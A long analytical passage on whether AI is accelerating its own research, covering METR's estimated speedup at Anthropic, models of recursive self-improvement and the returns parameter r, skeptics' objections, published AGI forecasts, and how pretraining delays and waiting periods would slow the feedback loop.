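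The most relevant series is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware, which tracks software progress on a small scale. By 2026, training time had fallen about 700-fold from that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. AI received credit for only five of the contest's improvements, which together made up a fairly small share of the progress. Progress has been steadier since September 2025, and contestants may have used AI without saying so.

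This is the best public evidence against a large speedup, and Cunningham and Rush found it puzzling. They suggest that people may have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws than to improve algorithms, or that algorithms are harder for AI. They also think it quite plausible that AI companies are making algorithmic discoveries at a growing rate and keeping them secret. Anthropic has limited how much its public models can help with building leading AI systems, so outsiders who enter these contests may have weaker tools than its own staff. Secrecy would explain why the public record is flat despite METR's later finding at Anthropic, but that explanation is convenient and outsiders cannot test it.

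In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, its system for improving algorithms, had made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had launched and monitored the training of a small helper model, and that the resulting improvements raised the efficiency of text generation by more than 15%.

These gains are real but small next to the normal pace of progress. If software improves threefold a year, a company would expect a 15% gain every six or seven weeks. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, it would expect one about every three weeks. A few such examples can't show that overall progress has sped up, because companies choose which ones to announce.

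METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and the speedup may be quite different elsewhere. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Google DeepMind's was much lower because its models were worse at coding and at working as agents, though its staff might have been using Anthropic's models. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but this plan tells us little about how fast its research goes now. The amount of compute or number of colleagues that OpenAI's researchers were willing to give up to keep their agents implied a much smaller uplift than Anthropic's staff report.

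### What a doubling does to a century

Suppose that AGI is a hundred years away at the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and that the speedup from AI stays constant. If METR's central figures are right, AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and AGI would take about 58 years. At the low end of METR's range, where the total speedup is 1.3 and AI still accounts for 80% of it, AGI would take about 81 years. At the high end, it would take about 38.

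These are not quite human-only years, because researchers already had some help from AI during METR's baseline period. Their compute was also growing quickly. We therefore can't simply divide Hanson's two to four centuries by 1.7, because his estimate assumes the slower progress of the 1990s and 2000s. We also can't do this with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 95 years, which assume that compute doesn't grow.

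The doubling also applies to well-specified tasks. If AI doubled the speed of half of the hundred years of research but did not speed up the other half, which might include work such as finding the right questions to ask, the research would take 75 years.

A year of research at double speed saves only one year of the century. Doing the century's research in a decade would take an average speedup of tenfold, which is far above anything METR measured. The doubling is therefore compatible with AGI being decades away, or a few years away if little research remains.

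METR's estimate makes it harder to defend a forecast that AGI is a century away in calendar time. Someone who accepts the estimate and still expects AGI around 2126 has to believe either that the speedup will fade or that about 170 years of work remained at the pace of 2024 and 2025.

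## Whether the speedup would keep growing by itself

The speedup from AI could keep growing through a feedback loop. Better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers, which then improve the software again. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), though some use the term for any AI that helps with AI research and others only for AI that quickly reaches superintelligence without human help.

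Diminishing returns work against the loop, because each improvement takes more work than the last.

### A model of the loop

A simple equation captures both forces. Let *S* be the level of software, measured by how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do with it, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then:

growth rate of *S* = *L*^*a* × *S*^(−*b*)

The exponent *a* measures how much adding labour helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for chips. The exponent *b* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

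Once AI does all the research, *L* rises in proportion to *S*, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(*a* − *b*), so each doubling of software takes 2^(*b* − *a*) times as long as the one before. Returns to research, *r*, equal *a*/*b*. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if it is below 1, each takes longer and the acceleration fades.

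Suppose that *b* is 1 and that the first doubling takes a month.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 9 days | 5.8 months |
| 1 | Same length | 1 month | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 6.5 months | 30 months |

With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 months. Software cannot improve infinitely, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. With *r* at 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, but software still becomes about a thousand times more efficient in two and a half years.

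A loop that fades can therefore still produce a great deal of progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next when the number is above 1 and die away when it is below 1. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. This makes the current speed of progress a poor guide to whether the loop can sustain itself.

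*r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but *b* also affects how sharply. If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.25, *r* is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, and the infinite series lasts 29 months instead of 7.7. Acceleration is also slow when *r* is barely above 1. With *b* at 1 and *r* at 1.02, the series lasts six years. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by economists, makes a similar point about the whole economy, where growth close to the threshold for an explosion might take many decades to become apparent.

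### Estimating r from the past

Software has improved at a fairly steady rate for years while research effort has grown fast. In the model, this happens only if the extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty. In that case, *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. If software doubles twice a year while effort doubles once, *r* is 2.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this method in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They considered what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research and the supply of chips then stopped growing. They gathered estimates of how quickly AI software had become more efficient.

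| Software | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, running the model | 15 months |
| Image recognition, training the model | 16 months |
| Translation, training | 4 to 6 months |
| Go, training | 4 months |
| Dota, a video game, training | 25 days |
| Language models, training | 8 months |
| Language models, running costs | 3.6 months |

They gave most weight to language models and settled on about six months. The running-cost figure is probably too fast, because it also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. The training figure is probably too slow, because it leaves out improvements that companies make after the main training run.

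They estimated that software had improved faster than the number of researchers had grown, so they concluded that *r* was probably above 1. If so, the first AI able to do all of the research might produce dramatically better AI within months, without new chips. They also suspected that new abilities, which are hard to measure, had mattered more than gains in efficiency.

The weak point is the definition of effort, because companies gained far more chips for experiments during those years as well as more researchers. Crediting all the progress to the researchers makes *r* too high for a scenario in which the number of chips stops growing. Later work by Forethought lowered *r* to correct for this, and raised it because AI researchers would become smarter as well as more numerous. The resulting range was 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

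### How large and fast an explosion might be

In that later work, Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated what would happen after AI took over all AI research. They assumed that the AI could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but their median for the initial speedup was only eightfold, because the supply of chips for experiments would stay the same.

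They assumed that software had recently been doubling every three months, so at the median speedup the first doubling would take about 11 days. That starting pace is generous, since it amounts to sixteenfold growth a year, well above even Epoch AI's best guess. If the true pace is slower, the whole timetable becomes proportionally longer.

The simulation also includes a ceiling on software improvement. Davidson and Houlden guessed that software could improve by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16 before reaching the limits of what chips can do. They estimated that the first four factors of ten would make training as efficient as human learning, and they called the rest partly guesswork. In the simulation, *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling.

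Under this assumption, if *r* starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, counted in doublings. With a ceiling ten orders of magnitude away, progress would speed up for only five or six doublings and then begin to slow, though it would remain faster than the recent pace for at least ten more doublings.

| Progress at the recent overall rate | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
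|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | About 60% | About 40% |
| Ten years or more | About 20% | About 10% |

Assuming half of recent progress came from chips and half from software, software alone would need six years' worth of software progress to produce three years of overall progress. Three years was the gap between GPT-2, which produced mostly incoherent text, and the first ChatGPT. Fitting 30 years of progress into one year would take a further 30 orders of magnitude of software gains or a wholly new kind of AI.

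Some of the simulation's assumptions make its forecast too cautious and others make it too bold. It leaves out the chips that companies would probably keep buying, which would add to progress. But it also leaves out any pause for people to understand what the AI has built, check that it is safe or settle legal questions. It assumes that enough labour can always make up for missing compute, but the evidence on compute bottlenecks is inconclusive. Davidson and Houlden put little faith in the exact numbers.

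For reaching AGI, the initial jump in research speed may matter more than any later acceleration. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures, AGI is at most about 7.5 years of human-only research beyond a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). A progress multiplier that stayed at 8 would cover that in about eleven months. So the value of *r* after AI takes over the research matters most if AGI is still decades of human-only research away at that point. Otherwise, it matters more whether the loop is strong enough now, while people still do much of the work.

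### The strength of the loop today

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress if researchers, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. They avoid the term RSI as too vague, and their test uses scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Judging by how scores have risen with computing power, a model needs about 15% more efficient software to gain one point. Each efficiency gain makes the next one harder to find. Software efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so keeping the same pace after a 15% gain takes about 15% more effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher adds at least 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet that condition if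 switching models made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold increase over 16 points is compound growth of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

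The true figure is probably lower still. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and labour is only part of research effort. Under the square-root rule, four times the labour counts as twice the effort, which gives about 4% per point.

However, the threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of software progress used to calculate it. If software had been improving tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research effort had still grown threefold, the threshold would drop to about 7%. The 9% figure would then exceed it, but the 4% figure would still fall short. Effort may also have grown more than threefold, which would push the threshold back up. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months.

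There may also be a recent rise that the average over 16 points doesn't show, because each point gained seems to help researchers more as models improve. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped them much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a July note on the paper for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham called the calibration very loose and a first draft. They found no overwhelming argument that the loop will fizzle out and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

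Even a loop that passes the test might not lead to AGI. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad ones that make it useful in the rest of the economy. AI might keep getting better at tuning training code, which a program can score, but improve slowly at messier work for lack of good data. Software efficiency would then rise quickly while AGI was still some way off. They also think a narrow system being optimized for benchmark scores could happen to find a much better way of learning and so become broad.

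A loop can also start strongly and then stall. Suppose training needs two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, with the biggest gains where results are easy to check.

Revenue creates another, slower feedback loop. Better AI earns more money, which pays for chips and data that make AI better again. This could sustain a software loop that is too weak to keep going by itself, as long as factories and power plants can keep up with demand.

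### Naam's estimate

The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam, an early and accurate forecaster of cheap solar power, argued in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, because each improvement now produces only a tenth to a fifth of the further improvement needed to keep up the pace. Naam still expects very fast progress and thinks fully autonomous self-improvement will come at some point, but doubts that it would run away.

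Naam's reason is that each gain in AI ability speeds up research by less than the last, and that each further gain in software takes more work and more chips.

The formula from Cunningham and colleagues shows how a shortfall of that size could arise. METR's survey of technical workers found that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Over 16 points on the index, that is about 2% to 4% a point, so the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger to reach the 15% threshold. This overlaps with the lower half of Naam's range. If Anthropic's fourfold uplift is taken at face value, the loop would need to be only about 1.8 times stronger. The size of the shortfall therefore depends heavily on which survey is used.

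Naam also relies on OpenAI's records of how its models handle real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, while the best model in METR's tests managed about three hours. A machine that improves itself without people would have to complete many such tasks in sequence, some lasting weeks. Naam adds that Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads or collaborates on most of the company's R&D, include no tasks that Claude completed entirely by itself.

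The gap exists partly because the two measures are defined differently. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, while OpenAI's researchers may step in for many reasons, including changing their minds about what they want. Naam grants that the two measures are not directly comparable. The records also end in July, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Still, they are the closest public evidence on how long AI can do research unsupervised, and they are hard to reconcile with an imminent explosion.

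In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam challenges the idea that huge numbers of AI researchers would overcome the problem. In the experiments so far, running more agents in parallel finishes a batch of problems sooner but does little to help them solve harder ones. In the model above, this would make *a* small. The evidence is thin, as Naam says, and one prominent case points the other way. Many people credit a large group of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem.

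### Whether METR's finding changes the picture

Noah Smith published Naam's posts in his newsletter, and his essay *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists the lack of any sign of acceleration among Naam's main arguments. After Naam wrote the posts, METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had become about 1.9 times as fast. That finding removes the argument, at least for Anthropic.

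This does less to undermine the claim that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because a loop of any strength can double the pace. Under the square-root rule, Cotra's guess of a tenfold labour uplift counts as about 3.2 times as much research effort. Spread over 16 points, that is an average gain of about 7% a point, or half the 15% threshold. Anthropic's newest models have gained more than 16 points, so the average is lower. By this rough estimate, the loop would need to be at least twice as strong to sustain itself, a much smaller gap than Naam's.

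If software was improving tenfold a year before the speedup, the threshold would also be about 7%, and the loop would be close to sustaining itself. Nobody outside the companies knows which rate is right. Yearly records of a company's algorithmic efficiency would do more to settle the question than another survey of its staff.

According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter, some researchers at rival companies pointed out that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' abilities. If so, much of the speedup may come from chips for experiments, as Tadepalli argued, and chip purchases cannot grow at that rate for long. Smith's essay also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of it had cost more than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting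 harder to find.

### Thin data behind r

Every estimate of *r* depends on a short and incomplete record. Forethought's work draws heavily on a 2024 survey of methods by Besiroglu and colleagues, which covered only four kinds of software: image recognition, game-playing systems that learn from limited experience, and two kinds of program that solve logic and planning problems. The image-recognition data spanned ten years and the game-playing data four. None of these programs has close to the range of abilities an AI researcher needs.

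The record outside AI gives reason to doubt that the loop would sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. Eth and Davidson looked at many kinds of algorithms and found that nearly half had hardly improved over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency in under a year. Whether *r* is above 1 may depend on which of these groups AI training belongs to.

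These models may also leave out the most important kind of improvement, which is AI making itself smarter. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that they treat better software as a way to run more researchers of the same quality. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he calls the result an efficiency explosion and regards it as a lower limit on what could happen, because it excludes gains in intelligence.

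*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from the newsletter Interconnects, instead predicts that the models will overstate progress. It argues that adding agents and compute brings more repetition and waste, and it repeats Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that understanding intelligence gets harder as the science advances. This amounts to claiming that *b* is large and rising, which is plausible, but the essay gives no way to estimate how large it is or how fast it rises.

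### Training runs that take months

The equation treats software as improving continuously, but a company has to train a new model to get most of the benefit, and a big training run takes months. Ord calls the time each loop takes the "generation time". He proves that progress cannot become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero.

Suppose each generation takes three months and the gain doubles every time, so that the first generation makes software 2 times better, the second 4 times better again, then 8, then 16. Software would be about a thousand times better after a year and about 70 billion times better after two. This growth is enormously fast, but it never becomes infinite at any date. Ord concludes that accelerating progress would probably end when companies could no longer shorten the cycle.

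Companies can shorten training runs to some extent. If software became 100 times as efficient, a company could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a tenth of the time, cutting a 90-day run to nine days. Eth and Davidson think such savings could let progress keep accelerating, and the later simulation's broad conclusions held when it included them. But gains used to shorten training can't also be used to improve the model, so the explosion is slower than the simple equation suggests.

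Months-long training runs are a much weaker objection to AGI arriving early than to an explosion. If AGI is only a few model generations away, it would still arrive within a few years even if each generation took three to six months.

### Ceilings

Progress may also stop at a limit well before an explosion. Genewein and colleagues expect some friction to slow growth long before it becomes infinite, as usually happens in nature, so that growth follows an S-shaped curve. They acknowledge that nobody knows where the friction would set in.

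One possible limit is the size of training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to the size of the training run that a company can afford. If the supply of chips stays fixed, ability rises with each better algorithm until the algorithms need larger runs than the chips can support, and then it stops rising. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence that many efficiency gains appear only at large scale suggests that reality is somewhere between this case and the simple equation, where the size of the run makes no difference.

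Some individual improvements have limits too. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Erdil and a co-author have argued that a software explosion would yield at most about one factor of ten, far short of Davidson and Houlden's minimum of six. If that is right, AI-driven research would still bring AGI sooner, but software gains would end after a year or so of progress at Epoch AI's estimated rate, and further progress would depend on chips.

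### Twenty years from self-improvement to takeoff

The forum essay *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* describes a scenario in which AI learns to build its own successors between 2028 and 2032, but slow training cycles and a shortage of chips delay superintelligence until the 2040s.

The argument depends on language models thinking much faster than they learn. A model can think 100 to 1,000 times as fast as a person, but it gains a new deep skill only when someone trains the next model, which takes weeks or months. Smaller models would train faster but would not be good enough at research. Most of the research time would therefore be spent waiting for chips, whether people or AIs did the work. The rapid growth in chip production would also end just as AIs took over the research.

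AI would then have to build its way out of the shortage.

| Years | Step |
|---|---|
| 2028–2032 | AI automates the building of its next model |
| 2030–2034 | AI makes robots useful for most kinds of work |
| 2034–2039 | Robot-run factories can support as much chip production as human industry does |
| 2044–2050 | Ten more yearly doublings give about 1,000 times as much compute |

With 1,000 times the compute, a training cycle would take a thousandth of the time, and a century of research would take about five weeks. Research would then produce the missing ideas, such as a way for AI to learn as it works, within months, even if each would have taken centuries at the old pace.

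The essay presents this as an upper limit rather than the most likely course. Its author gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032, since someone could find the missing ideas at any time, and doubts that it could come after 2060 without a ban or some other disruption.

Readers objected that investors would build robots in large numbers before AI made them profitable, as they did with data centres, and that this would bring the later dates forward. Others doubted that chip production would slow as much as the essay assumes. The author replied that transistors are barely shrinking any more and that the supply of lithography machines is limited.

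The essay uses the term AGI for the slow-learning systems of 2028 to 2032, so the twenty years in its scenario come after AGI. Someone who thinks AGI must learn new skills on the job, as people do, would date it later, in the 2040s if the missing ideas did not come before then.

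## What forecasters expect from AI-driven research

After METR's report of November 5, 2026, several forecasters moved their dates earlier. Most of them now think AI will probably be able to take over AI research within about two years. They assume AI will keep doing more of the work, and many add the condition that nobody deliberately slows it down.

Lifland and colleagues published new dates five days after the report. Three days later Patel, who as recently as early 2026 had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, announced a change of mind. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard way of training chatbots on human feedback and now heads the Alignment Research Center, gave a forecast in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Mowshowitz then reviewed all three. Clark, who helps run Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, have also made forecasts.

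Two sceptics have also given dates. Erdil gave his in a debate with Kokotajlo, which Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) summarises. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave his in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* (late 2025).

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
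| Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Under 50% in 2027, but likely by the end of 2028 |
| Clark | AI research without humans | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
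| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Marcus | AGI | Probably not this decade |

Christiano's milestone is the most demanding in the table and has the shortest deadline, so a one-in-three chance is a more aggressive forecast than it looks beside the others. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), his reasoning starts from mathematics, where he argued that AI produced more advances in October than the previous decade had. He then asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. Machine learning is messier and needs more compute, but companies are putting far more money and attention into automating it.

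Christiano, the AI Futures Project and Mowshowitz all assume that nobody slows the work down. The AI Futures Project specified in August that its dates assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible. If a company missed those dates because it held a model back for legal or commercial reasons, that would not prove the forecast wrong.

### How the AI Futures Project arrives at 2027

Lifland and colleagues used several simple methods and one elaborate one.

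| What they extended | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, at the present pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift as Anthropic's staff report it | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's R&D at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra research speed that comes with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

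The first method assumes that AI's contribution stops growing. AI improves at the pace METR measured, its research taste improves linearly, and a SAR arrives when that taste matches the best human researchers'. The two dates differ only because the forecasters allowed for uncertainty about the model's settings in one of them.

The second method extends an exponential curve. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had already used a version of it in August to estimate when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They took the coding uplift from AI, subtracted 1 (an uplift of 1 means no help at all), and assumed the remainder doubles at a fixed rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated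 Coder at 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The date depends a good deal on the uplift assumed for August. If it was 4, as Anthropic's staff had estimated in the spring, the same calculation gives September 2027. If it was 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest credible figure, the calculation gives the spring of 2030. The November version, which covers all research work and uses a SAR as its target, relies on staff estimates that METR regards as very weak evidence. It is also too cautious because it leaves out further speedup from automation.

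The third method relies on the rapid growth in the share of Anthropic's R&D work that Claude leads. Patel notes that, by the company's count, this share rose from under 1% in February to more than 26% in August. But an AI that leads a task while people choose the goals may still be far from replacing the best human researchers, and the last tasks to automate are probably the hardest.

For the elaborate method, the forecasters ran their full model many times with different settings and kept only the runs in which AI had made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. The median SAR date in those runs is February 2027. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the date was later, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in the runs that meet both conditions.

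The February date is the least believable of the five. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Kirgis and colleagues' tests, in which agents dropped good ideas after a few hours, or with METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. The filter also keeps the settings of a model that had just failed a test. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, put the chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November below 4%.

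The agreement among the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them use data from Anthropic over the same few months. If Anthropic's recent progress was a lucky streak, most of the dates are too early. The forecasters say they published in a hurry and may have made errors, but they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

They also used a toy model by Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in around a year and therefore a SAR sometime in 2027. The prediction holds only if better software alone can keep progress accelerating, which Naam and others doubt.

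### The case for later dates

Erdil also now expects automation sooner. In 2025 he expected AI to automate all remote work in about 2045, and his median for full automation is now 2040. He and Kokotajlo agreed on more than Patel had expected. Both thought that the difference between 20% and over 50% was not huge, and that either was high enough to require a serious plan. For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, so by the end of 2027 it will be easy to tell whose forecast was closer.

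Marcus objected to *AI 2027* as a work of fiction with thin reasoning behind it. He granted that events could go exactly as the scenario described but thought it vastly more likely that they would not. The same is true of any detailed story about the future, so this doesn't by itself favour a late date over an early one. Marcus also took Kokotajlo's revised dates as a concession that AGI would probably not come this decade, but Kokotajlo has since withdrawn that concession by moving the dates earlier again. Marcus could still be right about AGI, but METR's measurement has made his forecast harder to defend than it was in 2025.

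Marcus's better point is that talk of imminent AGI helps companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise money. That is a reason to discount what Clark and Hassabis say, but it applies much less to the AI Futures Project, which wants the companies to pause.

Other doubters give no date. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, accept that the evidence supports rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but they think it much less clear how much this automation would speed up progress in AI capabilities. Forecasts of AGI soon after a SAR in 2027 depend on a large speed-up.

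Experts seem to agree much more about whether an explosion is possible than about when it would happen. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 experts in 2025, 23 of whom said that automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Because they said only that it "could", even Erdil, who thinks an explosion before 2029 is unlikely, could agree without contradiction. In the 2023 survey, by contrast, nearly half of the researchers asked how likely a similar argument was to be correct thought it unlikely. Twenty-five interviews also can't show how common a view is in the whole field.

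### Four revisions in twenty months

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions since *AI 2027* appeared.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
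| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

Even the original scenario was faster than its creators expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome, and reports that Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing it. They kept 2027 because he still thought it was the single most likely year.

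The December revision came mainly from correcting how the model treated early AI speedups. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had, so the choice of model alone can shift a forecast as much as a year of new developments.

Kokotajlo noticed at the time that the model conflicted with an intuition that full automation of coding was less than five years away. Kokotajlo decided the intuition was probably wrong and moved most of the way to the model's later dates, but so far the intuition has held up better than the model.

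New evidence played a bigger part in April. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) used new results from METR's tests to revise their estimates of how quickly the length of task AI can do doubles, from every 5.5 months to every 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length that full automation of coding would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 seemed so impressive. Both changes made the forecast date earlier, though the second was a matter of judgement. In August, their two new methods, based on coding uplift and company revenue, gave dates close to the one from task length, and the medians moved only a little.

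The November revision was the largest for Lifland. A SAR can do the coding as well as the rest of the research, so a SAR in 2027 means an Automated Coder by then. Lifland's August median for the coder was January 2030, so one report moved it at least two years earlier in under three months.

These revisions are less alarming than they look, because Lifland's stated uncertainty was always wide. In August, his 10th and 90th percentile dates for an Automated Coder were June 2027 and October 2070. A forecaster with a range this wide should expect its median to move when good evidence arrives. Revisions in both directions are also a better sign than a date that slips by a year every year, as the dates for some promised technologies do.

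The dates deserve less trust than the ranges. The median was 2032 in December 2025, then moved about five years earlier over the next eleven months, and another report could move it back. The 4% is the strongest evidence against the model, because it means the forecasters were surprised by the quantity the model was built to predict.

According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team were also surprised. Mowshowitz thinks many of these people should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their progress in similar terms, and that some are now overreacting.

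Older forecasts have a mixed record. The AI Futures Project reports that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI for 2010 by comparing computers with the human brain, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg used much the same approach and arrived at the late 2020s, which is close to many current forecasts. Cotra's 2020 report gave 2050. Davidson's later model, which adds the effect of AI doing AI research, first gave 2040, and with updated figures for compute and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Some of these dates look plausible today, but nobody will know which were right until AGI arrives.

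### What slower research would buy

All the early dates would move later if the companies slowed down, and Anthropic has begun to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

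The AI Futures Project modelled how much the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities and found a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If all of Anthropic's research had stopped for six weeks, the company would have lost about 42 days of work.

The effect is so small because research continues while the run is delayed. Staff and AI agents keep testing ideas, and they can use the chips set aside for the run for experiments. At the usual estimate of threefold software progress a year, a run that starts six weeks late has software about 14% more efficient. At tenfold a year, the software is about 30% more efficient. The company mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model.

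Amodei's estimate and Lifland's measure different things. A six-week delay can make a company lose its lead over a rival but hardly change the date at which AI becomes dangerous. Lifland's figure also covers only the pretraining delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which reduces the labour that drives progress.

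Amodei (2026) considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable but wants to limit how fast AI can improve itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help build later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

| Measure | Median delay in the AI Futures Project's modelling |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days |
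| A 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | 2 weeks to a SAR, 4 weeks to TED-AI |
| A 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to a SAR, 3.5 to 5 months to TED-AI |
| Capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

A waiting period has a larger effect than a late training run because it interferes with the feedback loop. Each new model spends its first weeks unable to improve its successor, and these delays add up over successive generations. That is probably why the delay to TED-AI is longer than the delay to a SAR. Lifland warns that the figures for waiting periods of 60 to 90 days rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

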